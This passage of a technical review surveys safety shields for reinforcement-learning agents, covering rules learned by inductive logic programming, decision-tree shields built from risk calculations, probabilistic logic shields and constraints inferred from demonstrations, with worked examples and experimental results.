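| Pac-Man with 4 ghosts on a 17 × 19 map (training: 2 ghosts, 10 × 10) | DESPOT | −8.63 | 64.91 | 71.31 |
| The same map with less food and ghosts that always give chase | DESPOT | −4.84 | 13.28 | 14.67 |

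The learned rules did well, though not quite as well as the experts' rules. On the largest rock task, the learned rules needed less than half as much time per move. The DESPOT figures somewhat overstate their benefit, because in those runs the planner had no informative upper estimate of the score it could reach, which made the default way of acting more important. With POMCP, neither learned nor hand-written rules made a significant difference in Pac-Man.

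The hand-written rules for rocks also limit how often the agent checks the same rock. The learned rules cannot express this, because their predicates describe only the present.

Meli and colleagues also trained a neural network on the rock task. Training took about 20,000 runs and 1.5 hours, while generating 1,000 runs and learning the rules from them took about 0.3 hours. On larger grids, the planners with learned rules usually scored higher, although the network beat POMCP with four rocks on grids of 18 × 18 or more. The comparison gave the rules an advantage, because the planners had a model of how the world works and the network did not. It also compared agents, so it does not show that rules recognise danger better than an opaque classifier.

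### From suggestions to blocks

The effect of a bad rule depends on whether the agent can ignore it. Meli and colleagues learned a second set of rules from a weaker planner that ran only 1,024 simulations per decision. Under these rules, the choice of which rock to approach depended only on distance. When POMCP treated the rules as suggestions, it scored nearly as well as it did without rules. When it could simulate only the recommended actions, its scores fell sharply. A shield is at least as restrictive, so good results with learned suggestions do not show that the same rules would be safe to enforce.

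More data made the rules more stable but did not always improve their performance. Rules learned from 20%, 40% and 60% of the runs differed from the final set by an average of 41%, 34% and 17%, and those learned from 80% were identical to it. Yet the rules from 60% of the runs performed worse than those from 40%. The likely reason, which Meli and colleagues found by reading the rules, is that the agent would approach any rock that was at most 80% likely to be valuable, including rocks that were almost certainly worthless. The average difference between the rule sets did not reveal this fault.

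An expert can prevent some of these mistakes by fixing the form of the rule in advance. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, ask the expert for a template with blanks, such as "move fast when the probability that the path is clear is at least x". A solver then chooses values that match as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible, within any strict limits the expert sets. This is not ILP, because the expert has already chosen and combined the predicates. The completed rules form a shield that removes forbidden actions before the planner searches. If no actions remain, the agent takes a default safe action.

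The first test used a standard puzzle with two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that deducts 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. After hearing the tiger once, the agent is 85% sure where it is, and opening the other door would lose 6.5 points on average. After hearing it on the same side again, the agent is 97% sure, and opening the other door would gain about 6.7 on average. The expert's template required the agent to be more than 90% sure before opening a door and to treat both doors alike.

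Mazzi and colleagues deliberately misconfigured the planner so that it sometimes settled on an action too early, then learned the shield's thresholds from those runs. At the worst setting, the planner averaged −4.17 points without the shield and 3.70 with it, the same as a correctly configured planner. The shield changed 647 decisions over 1,000 games, and none when the planner was configured correctly.

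The expert probably contributed more than the learning did. The expert's limit had already ruled out opening a door too soon, and any threshold between 90% and 97% produces the same behaviour because the agent's confidence jumps from 85% to 97%.

In the second test, a simulated robot had to travel quickly along a partly obstructed path, and the shield restricted only its top speed. With the planner correctly configured, the shield intervened 7 times in about 3,500 steps and raised the average score from 24.7 to 26.0. With the planner at its worst setting, the shield intervened 171 times, but the improvement was not statistically significant, in part because the planner also made mistakes at lower speeds, which the shield did not cover. Mazzi and colleagues report scores that combine speed and collisions, so it is unclear how many collisions the shield prevented.

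The shield also allows some actions that narrowly break its rules, because the traces don't cover every situation. If a rule permits high speed only when the risk of collision is below 5%, the shield may still allow it at 5.2%. This tolerance is useful, but anyone who inspects the rule needs to know about it too.

### Extending rules to new situations

The rule about holes applies in all four directions because it contains a variable for direction. Many rule learners have no such variables and must learn a separate rule for each direction. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking people to describe the symmetries of the environment. Their system, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from a neural network that has already learned a task, using a rule learner called RIPPER rather than ILP.

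Some of the rules describe what the network does and others what it avoids. For example, the network may have learned not to go north when a ghost is close in that direction. LEGIBLE rotates this rule to cover the other three directions. It then enforces the four rules together and tests whether the agent's score improves. An improvement suggests that the network had learned something useful in one situation and failed to apply it in similar ones.

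Tappler and colleagues tested this in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments. After they combined the most helpful groups of rules, the average score rose from 1,591 to 2,014 on the original Pac-Man level and from 48 to 194 in one of the driving environments. Training the networks for twice as long gave average scores of only 1,552 and 74, respectively.

In three of the five driving environments, randomly generated rules of similar size improved the score more often than the mined rules did, so the mined rules were not always responsible for the benefit. In the simplest highway environment, 14% of the random groups helped, compared with 5% of the mined groups. The mined rules were clearly better in Pac-Man, where rotating the map changes nothing important. The method therefore depends on people choosing the right symmetries. It also starts from what the network already avoids in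 some situations, so it is unlikely to discover a danger that the network never learned to avoid.

A rule that fits a network's decisions in one set of runs may fit them poorly in another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "activation rate" to measure how well learned rules match what an agent does. A high rate would mean that the rules describe the agent accurately, but not that the agent behaves safely.

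### Shields with rules written by people

Probabilistic logic shields have a similar name but a different purpose: people write the safety rules, and the agent learns to act under them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, designed them for agents with unreliable sensors. A neural network estimates the probability of each basic fact, such as "there is an obstacle in front", and the written rules turn these estimates into the probability that each action is safe. The shield then adjusts the agent's choices:

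new probability of an action = old probability × (probability that the action is safe / average probability of safety across the agent's choices).

In their example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the agent would accelerate half the time and all its other actions are perfectly safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, so the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 22%. An ordinary shield would have to allow or forbid the action.

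Yang and colleagues trained agents in two grid games and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, the probabilistic shield reduced violations by 51% compared with no shield and by about 25% compared with an ordinary shield, and scores were slightly higher. In car racing, the ordinary shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. Rules written by people, like learned ones, can fail because a predicate is missing. In this case, the shield's facts described where the grass was but not the car's momentum, so it could not predict which actions would carry the car off the track.

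Looking further ahead reduced violations but required much more computation. In the Pac-Man game, the normalised number of violations fell from 0.82 when the shield checked one step ahead to 0.65 with two steps and 0.57 with three. But the logical circuit that the shield had to evaluate grew from 116 elements for one step to 373,676 for four, at which point each evaluation took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reduces the computation needed to look ahead by learning how safe whole behaviours are, each lasting several steps. In a simulated city, this led to far fewer violations than shielding single actions. However, the system learns safety estimates rather than new rules.

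Learning can also supply the predicates for rules that people have written. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) trains a network to evaluate predicates from a robot's raw observations. The training labels may record only whether each rule as a whole was satisfied.

### Learning from violations

Grid games make rule learning easier in ways that matter for safety. The simulator gives correct values for the predicates, or can at least calculate their probabilities. The designers know every hazard in advance and can include a predicate for each. An agent can meet a ghost thousands of times without causing real harm. Success in these games shows that the search works when the right predicates are available, but not how many unforeseen dangers a rule would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise where only one action in a thousand is dangerous.

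*EvoPlan* (2026) relaxes a few of these conditions. It uses evolutionary search instead of ILP to find readable constraints in driving and robot-navigation data. Its shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action. In simulated navigation among people, it removed 82% of one controller's avoidable contacts and 93% of another's, while changing their success rates by at most 1.1 percentage points. The constraints did not come from either controller, so this is better evidence of transfer than a test on a larger version of the same grid.

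ILP has also been used on records of real accidents. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns rules about when two aircraft on or near a runway are in danger of colliding. Accident and incident reports supply the positive examples, and routine aircraft movements supply the negative ones. A language model extracts facts from the reports, and a model that can read images extracts them from airport maps overlaid with aircraft tracks. Both models must use a fixed list of predicates chosen by experts. An ILP system called Popper then searches for the rules. *World2Rules* uses ILP to write a set of rules from scratch, which goes further than the system by Ma and colleagues, where ILP picks out predicates for refining existing rules.

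The extracted facts contain errors, so Wang and colleagues filter them heavily. They pair each report with one routine observation and discard the pair if Popper cannot find a rule that separates the two. They then add the remaining pairs one at a time, keeping each only if some set of rules perfectly fits it and everything accepted so far. The final rules achieved an F1 score 23.6% higher than a purely neural method and 43.2% higher than a version that ran ILP in a single pass. These figures imply that the neural method outperformed single-pass ILP, so the filtering was essential to the result.

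All the dangerous cases come from text and all the harmless ones from images, so a rule could reflect a difference in how the two models describe an airport rather than a difference in danger. Testing on accidents and routine movements recorded in the same way would help to rule this out.

The filtering may also remove evidence that a safety monitor needs. The system may discard an unusual accident that conflicts with the accepted cases, because it looks the same as an extraction error. After learning, the system also deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the rule that covers the most. If that rule covered 50 accidents, the system would delete a correct rule that covered nine others.

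## Simulation experiments with decision-tree shields

A decision-tree shield usually starts from a model of the environment, whereas ILP learns what is dangerous from labelled examples. A program uses the model to calculate how risky each action is in each state, and a tree learner turns the results into questions that a person can follow. The calculated risks are exact for the model, so the main worries are whether the model is accurate and whether the tree is small enough to read.

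### Calculating the risk of an action

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Rieder and colleagues define the risk of a state s as the lowest probability of failure within the next h steps that any policy (any way of choosing actions) can achieve:

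risk(s, h) = minimum over all policies of P(failure within h steps, starting from s).

The risk of an action a is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1).

A failed state has risk 1, and any other state has risk 0 when no steps remain. The program then works upwards from zero remaining steps, one step at a time, setting the risk of a state to that of its safest action. The user sets a threshold, and the shield permits every action whose risk does not exceed it. In a dangerous state, where every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the safest one.

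Suppose a robot is walking along an icy quay, one metre from the water. It can walk straight on or step one metre inland, but either way there is a 10% chance that it slips one metre toward the water instead. The shield looks two steps ahead, and the threshold is 15%. If the robot walks straight on, it falls in immediately with probability 0.1. Otherwise it is still one metre from the water, where even the safest next move carries a 10% risk. So

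risk(straight on) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Stepping inland has a risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, where the second term is zero because a single slip from two metres away does not reach the water. The shield therefore blocks walking straight on and permits stepping inland, which makes this a critical state. With a threshold of 5%, the shield would block both actions, and the state would count as dangerous.

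The calculation assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible after the current step. A robot that keeps taking permitted risks can end up with a total risk well above 15%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield of the usual kind can always keep the total risk within a limit without ever interfering with an agent that already respects the limit. The counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, when the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal door in only one room respects the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always dies. When an agent in the first room reaches for the fatal door, the trace does not show which door it would have taken in the second.

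*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the agent a budget of risk, which it must divide among the possible next states before it acts. In the example, the agent would have to assign its whole budget to one room before the coin toss. But the permitted actions then depend on the remaining budget as well as the state, so a decision tree for such a shield would have to test both.

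### From a table to a tree

The calculation produces a table of the permitted actions for each state. The tree learner treats each row as a labelled example and splits the rows greedily with questions such as "is the distance at most 5 metres?" Rieder and colleagues let the tree grow until each leaf contains only one label, so the finished tree matches the table exactly. Tree learners usually stop earlier, because a tree that fits noisy data perfectly tends to predict badly, but a shield's table has no noise and covers every state in the model.

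Recording every permitted action makes the tree large. Suppose three neighbouring states permit "brake or go left", "brake or go right" and only "brake". A controller could use one "brake" leaf for all three, but a shield needs three leaves and two questions to separate them. Five actions can form 31 non-empty sets, and the tree needs another question wherever neighbouring states have different sets.

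The choice of predicates also affects the size of the tree. The tree can express "the gap is shorter than the braking distance" with one question if it has a predicate for that comparison, but it needs many questions about gap and speed if each question can mention only one quantity.

The table can be too large to compute, because it grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate risks while the agent is running, and only for decisions it may soon face. This worked in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, but it doesn't produce the complete table needed to build a tree that people could inspect in advance. In most of the experiments, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents that had never had one, even when the training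 penalised blocked actions.

### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues use a hierarchy of trees with three levels. The first-level tree sorts states into four risk classes: safe, critical, dangerous and failed. For each critical or dangerous leaf, a second-level tree lists the permitted actions. If the user asks why the shield blocked an action, the program builds a third tree from possible future runs in which the agent takes the blocked action and then behaves as safely as possible. The program collects the most likely runs that still end in failure until their combined probability reaches the threshold.

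In the earlier example, the vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. The first tree classifies this state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows the collision that would follow if the vehicle kept its speed.

The first tests used Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes. Each move had a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the threshold was 7.5%. In the third-level tree, moving north from one position led to a hole with probability 8%, just over the threshold. Rieder and colleagues generated ten random lakes for each size from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50. When holes covered about 15% of the grid, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the tables. At 4% coverage, the trees stayed small even on very large grids, but at 20% they grew, because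 cells surrounded by several holes are hard to classify as critical or dangerous. Tree size therefore depends heavily on how hazards interact, as well as on the size of the grid.

In the highway tests, a car had to keep 20 metres from other vehicles, and the shield permitted no risk. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft had to stay near the centre line of its path and within 20 degrees of the right heading. The last three columns give the number of nodes, including both questions and leaves.

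| Test | Table entries | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

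Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest highway case, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table. With the hierarchy, someone who wants to understand one decision has to consider about 102 nodes instead of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, with just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second. Some trees are also much larger than average. In the two-lane case with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes and the rest are small.

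The hierarchy is less useful for someone who wants to check the whole shield. A first-level tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If 15 of those leaves each needed a second-level tree of average size, the second level would contain about 680 nodes, more than the single tree.

The small tree sizes also depend on predicates that people supplied. For the highway, these included the distance left if the car accelerates, whether it is about to be alongside another vehicle, and whether it has room to brake. Rieder and colleagues report that another predicate for a few special cases would make the largest tree much smaller, but that writing it takes detailed knowledge of the problem. They measured how understandable a tree is by its number of nodes and left a user study for later. This measure favours trees with a few complicated questions over trees with many simple ones, but people may not find them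 easier to understand.

In training on Frozen Lake, agents with the shield learned to reach the goal, while agents without it stayed near the start to avoid the holes. In the largest highway test, the car crashed a few times even with a shield that permitted no risk. The tree matched the table, but the crashes happened because the model did not describe the simulator perfectly.

The main gap in the evidence on decision-tree shields is that Rieder and colleagues learn the tree but not the model behind it. Pranger and Könighofer make it easier to obtain a model by generating it automatically from a grid game. Their shielded agents quickly earned high rewards with few violations, while an unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept slipping into lava. Automatic generation works here because the game is a program with known rules. For a road or a company's file system, somebody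 has to write the model or a program has to learn it from experience.

### Learning the model from runs

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn the model while the agent is training. The agent crosses a slippery grid with pits, and the program describes each position in the agent's traces only by the type of ground and the directions of any adjacent pits. It combines the traces into a tree that counts what happened after each sequence of actions. It then merges points whose recorded futures do not differ significantly and turns the counts into probabilities. This produces an MDP, which the program uses to compute a shield that looks two steps ahead. The shield permits an action if its chance of avoiding a pit is at least 95% of the safest action's chance.

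Tappler and colleagues tested this on 24 grids, with three layouts in eight sizes. After every 1,000 training episodes, the program learned a new model and replaced the shield. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and they repeated each experiment 30 times. They plot the number of falls at each stage rather than listing totals:

- In the zigzag layout, where the way to the goal runs close to pits, the shield made almost no difference on the three smallest grids. On the fourth, falls began to decrease after about 7,000 episodes with the shield and after about twice as many without it. On the two largest grids, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently at the end of training.
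- In the layout with walls, shielded agents fell much less often on the largest grid. All 30 had learned to reach the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not managed this after 30,000.
- In the layout with slippery shortcuts, there was hardly any difference in falls or rewards on grids of any size, probably because the pits were further from the best routes.

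These shields did not prevent early accidents. At the start of training in the zigzag layout, agents consistently fell into pits, and the program needed some of those falls to learn where the danger was. During training, it treated actions it had never observed as harmless, because otherwise the shield would have blocked exploration. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues recommend assuming that unobserved actions lead to violations, which is closer to the cautious approach of the strike-out method.

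The way the program merges experiences also matters. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) adapts a learner that treats two situations as alike unless it finds a difference in the data. With little data, the original learner therefore often marks safe actions as unsafe. The adapted version merges situations only if they share a long stretch of behaviour. In the experiments, this significantly reduced harmful events during training, but the method requires that the same sequence of inputs, including those from the environment, always produce the same result.

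Learning is easier when people already know which outcomes are possible and only need to learn the probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume this and estimate a range for each probability. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it.

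In one of the five test environments, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. After training without a shield, 99.2% of runs were unsafe and the average score was 30.4. With a shield computed from the true model, 4.5% of runs were unsafe and the average score was 19.9. With a cautious learned shield, 3.9% were unsafe and the average score was 8.3. The learned shield was about as safe as the one from the true model, but the agent scored less than half as much with it.

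Caution did not always improve safety. In a test with two aircraft on crossing paths, the agent found an imperfect route early. The shield then held it to that route because the less explored alternatives looked riskier, though some may have been safer. The problem was again that blocked actions leave no evidence. An optimistic shield let the agent try more of the alternatives. Brorholt and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the agent take a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield permitted it. When they limited the random actions to permitted ones, agents in two environments failed to find better routes.

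How far ahead the shield looks can matter even more. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of failure, each 100 steps long. Learned shields that looked 75 steps ahead or less let it choose the risky road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. When the shields looked 100 steps ahead, no runs were unsafe. Near the gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average score fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

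### How a wrong probability becomes a wrong leaf

Suppose the robot walked straight on ten times in the traces from the icy quay and never slipped. If the true slip rate is 10%, this happens 35% of the time. A program that uses the observed frequency would estimate the slip rate as zero and calculate that walking straight on has no risk, when the true risk is 19%. The tree would then permit the action in a clear leaf. Fitting the tree more carefully would not help, because the tree already matches the table.

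A 95% confidence interval for the same ten observations runs from 0% to 31%. A shield that used the upper end would block the action, because the risk from the first step alone could exceed the 15% threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such intervals and prove that if the true probabilities lie inside all of them, every agent that obeys the shield stays within the limit on total risk.

The experiments compared shields based on single estimates with shields based on intervals in three environments, using between 10 and 20,000 observations for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when samples were small or moderate. Shields based on intervals met it, but earned lower rewards until there was more data. With too few observations, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measured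 safety rate comes from only 15 test runs in each of three repetitions, which is too few to detect small risks, so the proof is stronger evidence for the interval method than these tests are.

Even intervals have trouble with outcomes that never appear in the data, because no number of observations can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that people know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Showing the number of observations behind each leaf would help people reading the tree, since a leaf based on ten observations otherwise looks the same as one based on ten thousand.

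### Shields for continuous systems

Speed and position vary continuously, so no table can have a row for every state. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the possible states into small rectangular cells. In the main example, a player decides every tenth of a second whether to hit a bouncing ball, which must never come to rest. The tool used 1,300 intervals of velocity, 550 of height, and two conditions (moving or stopped), which makes 1,430,000 cells.

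The tool simulates each action from nine evenly spaced points in a cell and records where the ball ends up. It marks every cell where the ball has stopped as failed. It then marks any cell where every action can lead to a marked cell, and repeats this step until no more cells qualify. The shield permits only actions whose simulated outcomes all avoid the marked cells. Finally, the tool merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger rectangles, which become the leaves of a decision tree.

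| System | Cells | Rectangles after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk against a time limit | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

The merged shield permits exactly the same actions as the original. The reduction for the ball is a little less impressive than it looks, because half of the cells describe a stopped ball and those cells all have the same label. A tree with 2,972 leaves has at least 5,943 nodes, over ten times as many as the largest single highway tree. Brorholt and colleagues wanted shields compact enough for small devices, which is a much easier goal than making them readable. The shields for the water tank and the random walk might be small enough for a person to check.

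Although the merging is exact, the shield is built from a sample of simulations, which can miss a rare outcome. For systems with more randomness, the tool runs 20 simulations from each point instead of one. Brorholt and colleagues then tested each shield in 10,000 runs and saw no failures, so the failure rate is below about one run in 1,900, with 99% confidence. In the ball example, without a shield, an agent trained only to save effort never hit the ball and failed in all 10,000 runs. The simulations again came from a model that people had written, so these tests would not reveal errors in that model.

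### Trees copied from neural networks

Another method skips the model and fits a tree to the decisions of a trained neural network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) run the network and record which action it takes in each state. They then train a tree with up to 1,024 leaves to predict those actions, and the tree can replace the network.

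On simple tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks or better. In a pole-balancing task, the network scored 500 and the tree 488. In one version of a moon-landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, perhaps because the network had overfitted to its training. But the trees did much worse at controlling simulated bodies with several joints. A two-legged walker's score fell from 3,917 with the network to 1,815 with the tree, and a running robot's fell from 8,898 to 5,023. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves was too low for these tasks, although a larger tree would be even harder to read.

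A copied tree is also not a shield, because it gives only the action that the network would choose and doesn't show whether that action or any other is safe. If the network stays in control and the tree is used only to explain it, a reader may miss the cases where the two disagree.

Ringer and Tokic also shrank their trees by removing the branches that the agent used least, checking the average score after each round. The pole-balancing tree kept its performance with only six leaves. In another version of the moon-landing task, the results were erratic. The tree reached 90% of the network's score with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 116 and 78% with 32. Like Rieder and colleagues, they did not test the trees on people. They used the number of leaves as a measure of readability, but acknowledged that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to read than a smaller one.

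Removing rarely used branches from a safety monitor is risky because the branches that deal with rare dangers are among the least used. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some of these branches are essential, so they check the score. But suppose a branch prevents a crash that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 runs and reduce the agent's score for that run to zero. Removing the branch would lower the average score by only 0.1%, too little to notice when scores vary as much between runs as they do in the moon-landing task.

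## Experiments that infer constraints from demonstrations

Constraint learning works from demonstrations, which are runs by people or agents that already avoid the danger. It also needs a model or simulator of the environment and, in most versions, a description of the demonstrators' goal. It doesn't need the recorded accidents that ILP requires or the table of calculated risks that a decision-tree shield requires.

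### Why an unused shortcut is evidence

Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrators tend to choose rewarding paths but do not always choose the best one. If R is the total reward of a path and C is a set of constraints, then

P(path | C) = e^R / Z(C) for a path that respects C, and 0 for any other path.

Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that respect C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is exact only if every action has a predictable result. The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of their separate probabilities. A constraint does not change the reward of a path, so it can make the demonstrations more likely only by shrinking Z(C). It does this best by removing attractive paths that no demonstrator took. If the removed paths held a fraction q of the probability, then N demonstrations become

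(1 / (1 − q))^N

times as likely.

Suppose workers cross a building site from the gate to the office. A model based only on distance predicts that 60% will take the direct path under a crane, 30% will go round to the left and 10% to the right. Five workers cross, and all five go left. Under this model, the probability of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the direct path is forbidden, the probability of each worker going left rises to 75%, and the probability that all five do so rises to about 24%, which is about 98 times (2.5⁵) as high.

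Forbidding the right-hand path as well would raise the probability to 100%. In every problem, the constraints that best explain the demonstrations forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time. Each forbids a single state, a single action, or every step that has a certain feature. Their algorithm greedily picks the constraint that removes the most remaining probability without ruling out any demonstration. They prove that this removes at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

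The algorithm stops when the next constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed paths. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in their main tests a constraint had to reduce it by more than 0.1. Forbidding the right-hand path would reduce it by ln(1/0.75), or 0.29, so the algorithm would forbid that path even if it were harmless. If only the crane is dangerous, five workers will all go left by chance 24% of the time, leading to this mistake. With 20 workers, the figure is 0.3%.

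In one test, an agent crossed a 9×9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and some forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely move that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the observed paths closely, but many were false.

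Scobee and Sastry also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and had estimated people's ordinary preferences from walks across it when it was empty. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares, as well as three free squares. The marked squares were enough to make a planner unlikely to cross the obstacle, but a monitor that checked each square separately would let an agent step onto the obstacle's unmarked squares.

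### Neural networks instead of lists

A list of forbidden states is impractical when states vary continuously. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which Malik and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a neural network instead. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a path respects the constraints. In the usual version, the network scores each step and multiplies the scores, so one step that scores near zero rules out the whole path.

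Training alternates between two tasks. An agent first learns to maximize reward under the current constraint. The network then learns to give high scores to the demonstrators' steps and low scores to the agent's. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version of this second task as training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' steps from the agent's. The cycle repeats until the agent behaves like the demonstrators. A penalty on low scores discourages the network from forbidding everything unfamiliar. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, one difficulty is that the agent and the demonstrators often visit the same safe states. The network is then trained to score those states both high and low, and may classify them as forbidden.

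*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four such methods. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so the demonstrations came from agents trained with a known constraint. Each of five simulated robots had to stay on one side of a line, although the other side offered more reward. Two highway tests were built from recordings of German traffic. In one, a car had to stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other it had to keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles. Each method inferred a constraint from the demonstrations and then trained a new agent under it. The table shows how often that agent broke the true constraint in 100 runs.

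| Test | Reward penalty | Binary classifier | Maximum likelihood | Distribution of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Two-legged walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

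The maximum-likelihood method is the neural version of Scobee and Sastry's. The method in the last column learns a range of plausible constraints and requires the agent to satisfy all those it samples, which makes the agent more cautious. It did best overall, but no method was consistently the best. The reward-penalty method had the fewest violations on the highway, but it drove badly. Its average reward in the speed test was −19.3, while the other methods scored between −0.9 and 1.0.

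These are poor results for such simple constraints. For the running robot, the true constraint is that its position must be at least −3, which a logic rule could express with one comparison. An engineer who saw a 40% violation rate could not tell from the network whether it had learned the wrong threshold or was responding to something irrelevant, such as a joint angle. The new agent's training might also have caused the violations, since the test measures the agent's behaviour and not how accurately the network classifies states.

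Liu and colleagues also added demonstrations that broke the constraint. The new agents violated it significantly more often as the share of these faulty demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%. The maximum-likelihood method was the most robust, but it too did much worse at 80%. When the highway agents had to learn the speed and distance constraints together, they broke them about as often as before but earned much less reward.

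The later survey finds that most tests of ICRL still take place in simulation, and that researchers have not extensively studied whether the learned constraints work in real control tasks. It also notes that most methods learn fixed constraints. For example, a fixed minimum distance between cars may be longer than necessary in slow traffic but too short to be safe in bad weather.

The survey gives a good reason to learn constraints instead of penalties. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points and a detour earns 9, and demonstrators always take the detour. A learner could explain this with a constraint that forbids the shortcut or with a penalty of 1.5 points for taking it. If the detour later earns only 8 points, an agent with the penalty will take the shortcut, which is worth 8.5 points after the penalty, while an agent with the constraint will still take the detour.

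### Recovering a readable rule

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, tried to learn a logic rule in a continuous environment. An agent had to travel from the bottom left of a map to the top right in as few steps as possible without entering a forbidden region. The demonstrations came from an agent that knew about the region. Another agent learned the task without the constraint and went straight through the region.

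The method first generates examples of forbidden states. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the states that the demonstrators visited. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so if the unconstrained agent visited a state and the network reconstructs it badly, the state was probably attractive but forbidden. A second network then learns to separate these states from the demonstrators' states. Its three layers correspond to comparisons, "and" and "or", so people can convert the trained network into a logic rule. With clean demonstrations, the rule was:

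*A state is forbidden if x < 10.9 and y > 7.6.*

Its overlap with the true region (the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers) was 0.86. Baert and colleagues then replaced some of the demonstrations with runs that ignored the constraint.

| Demonstrations that ignored the constraint | Rule learned | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
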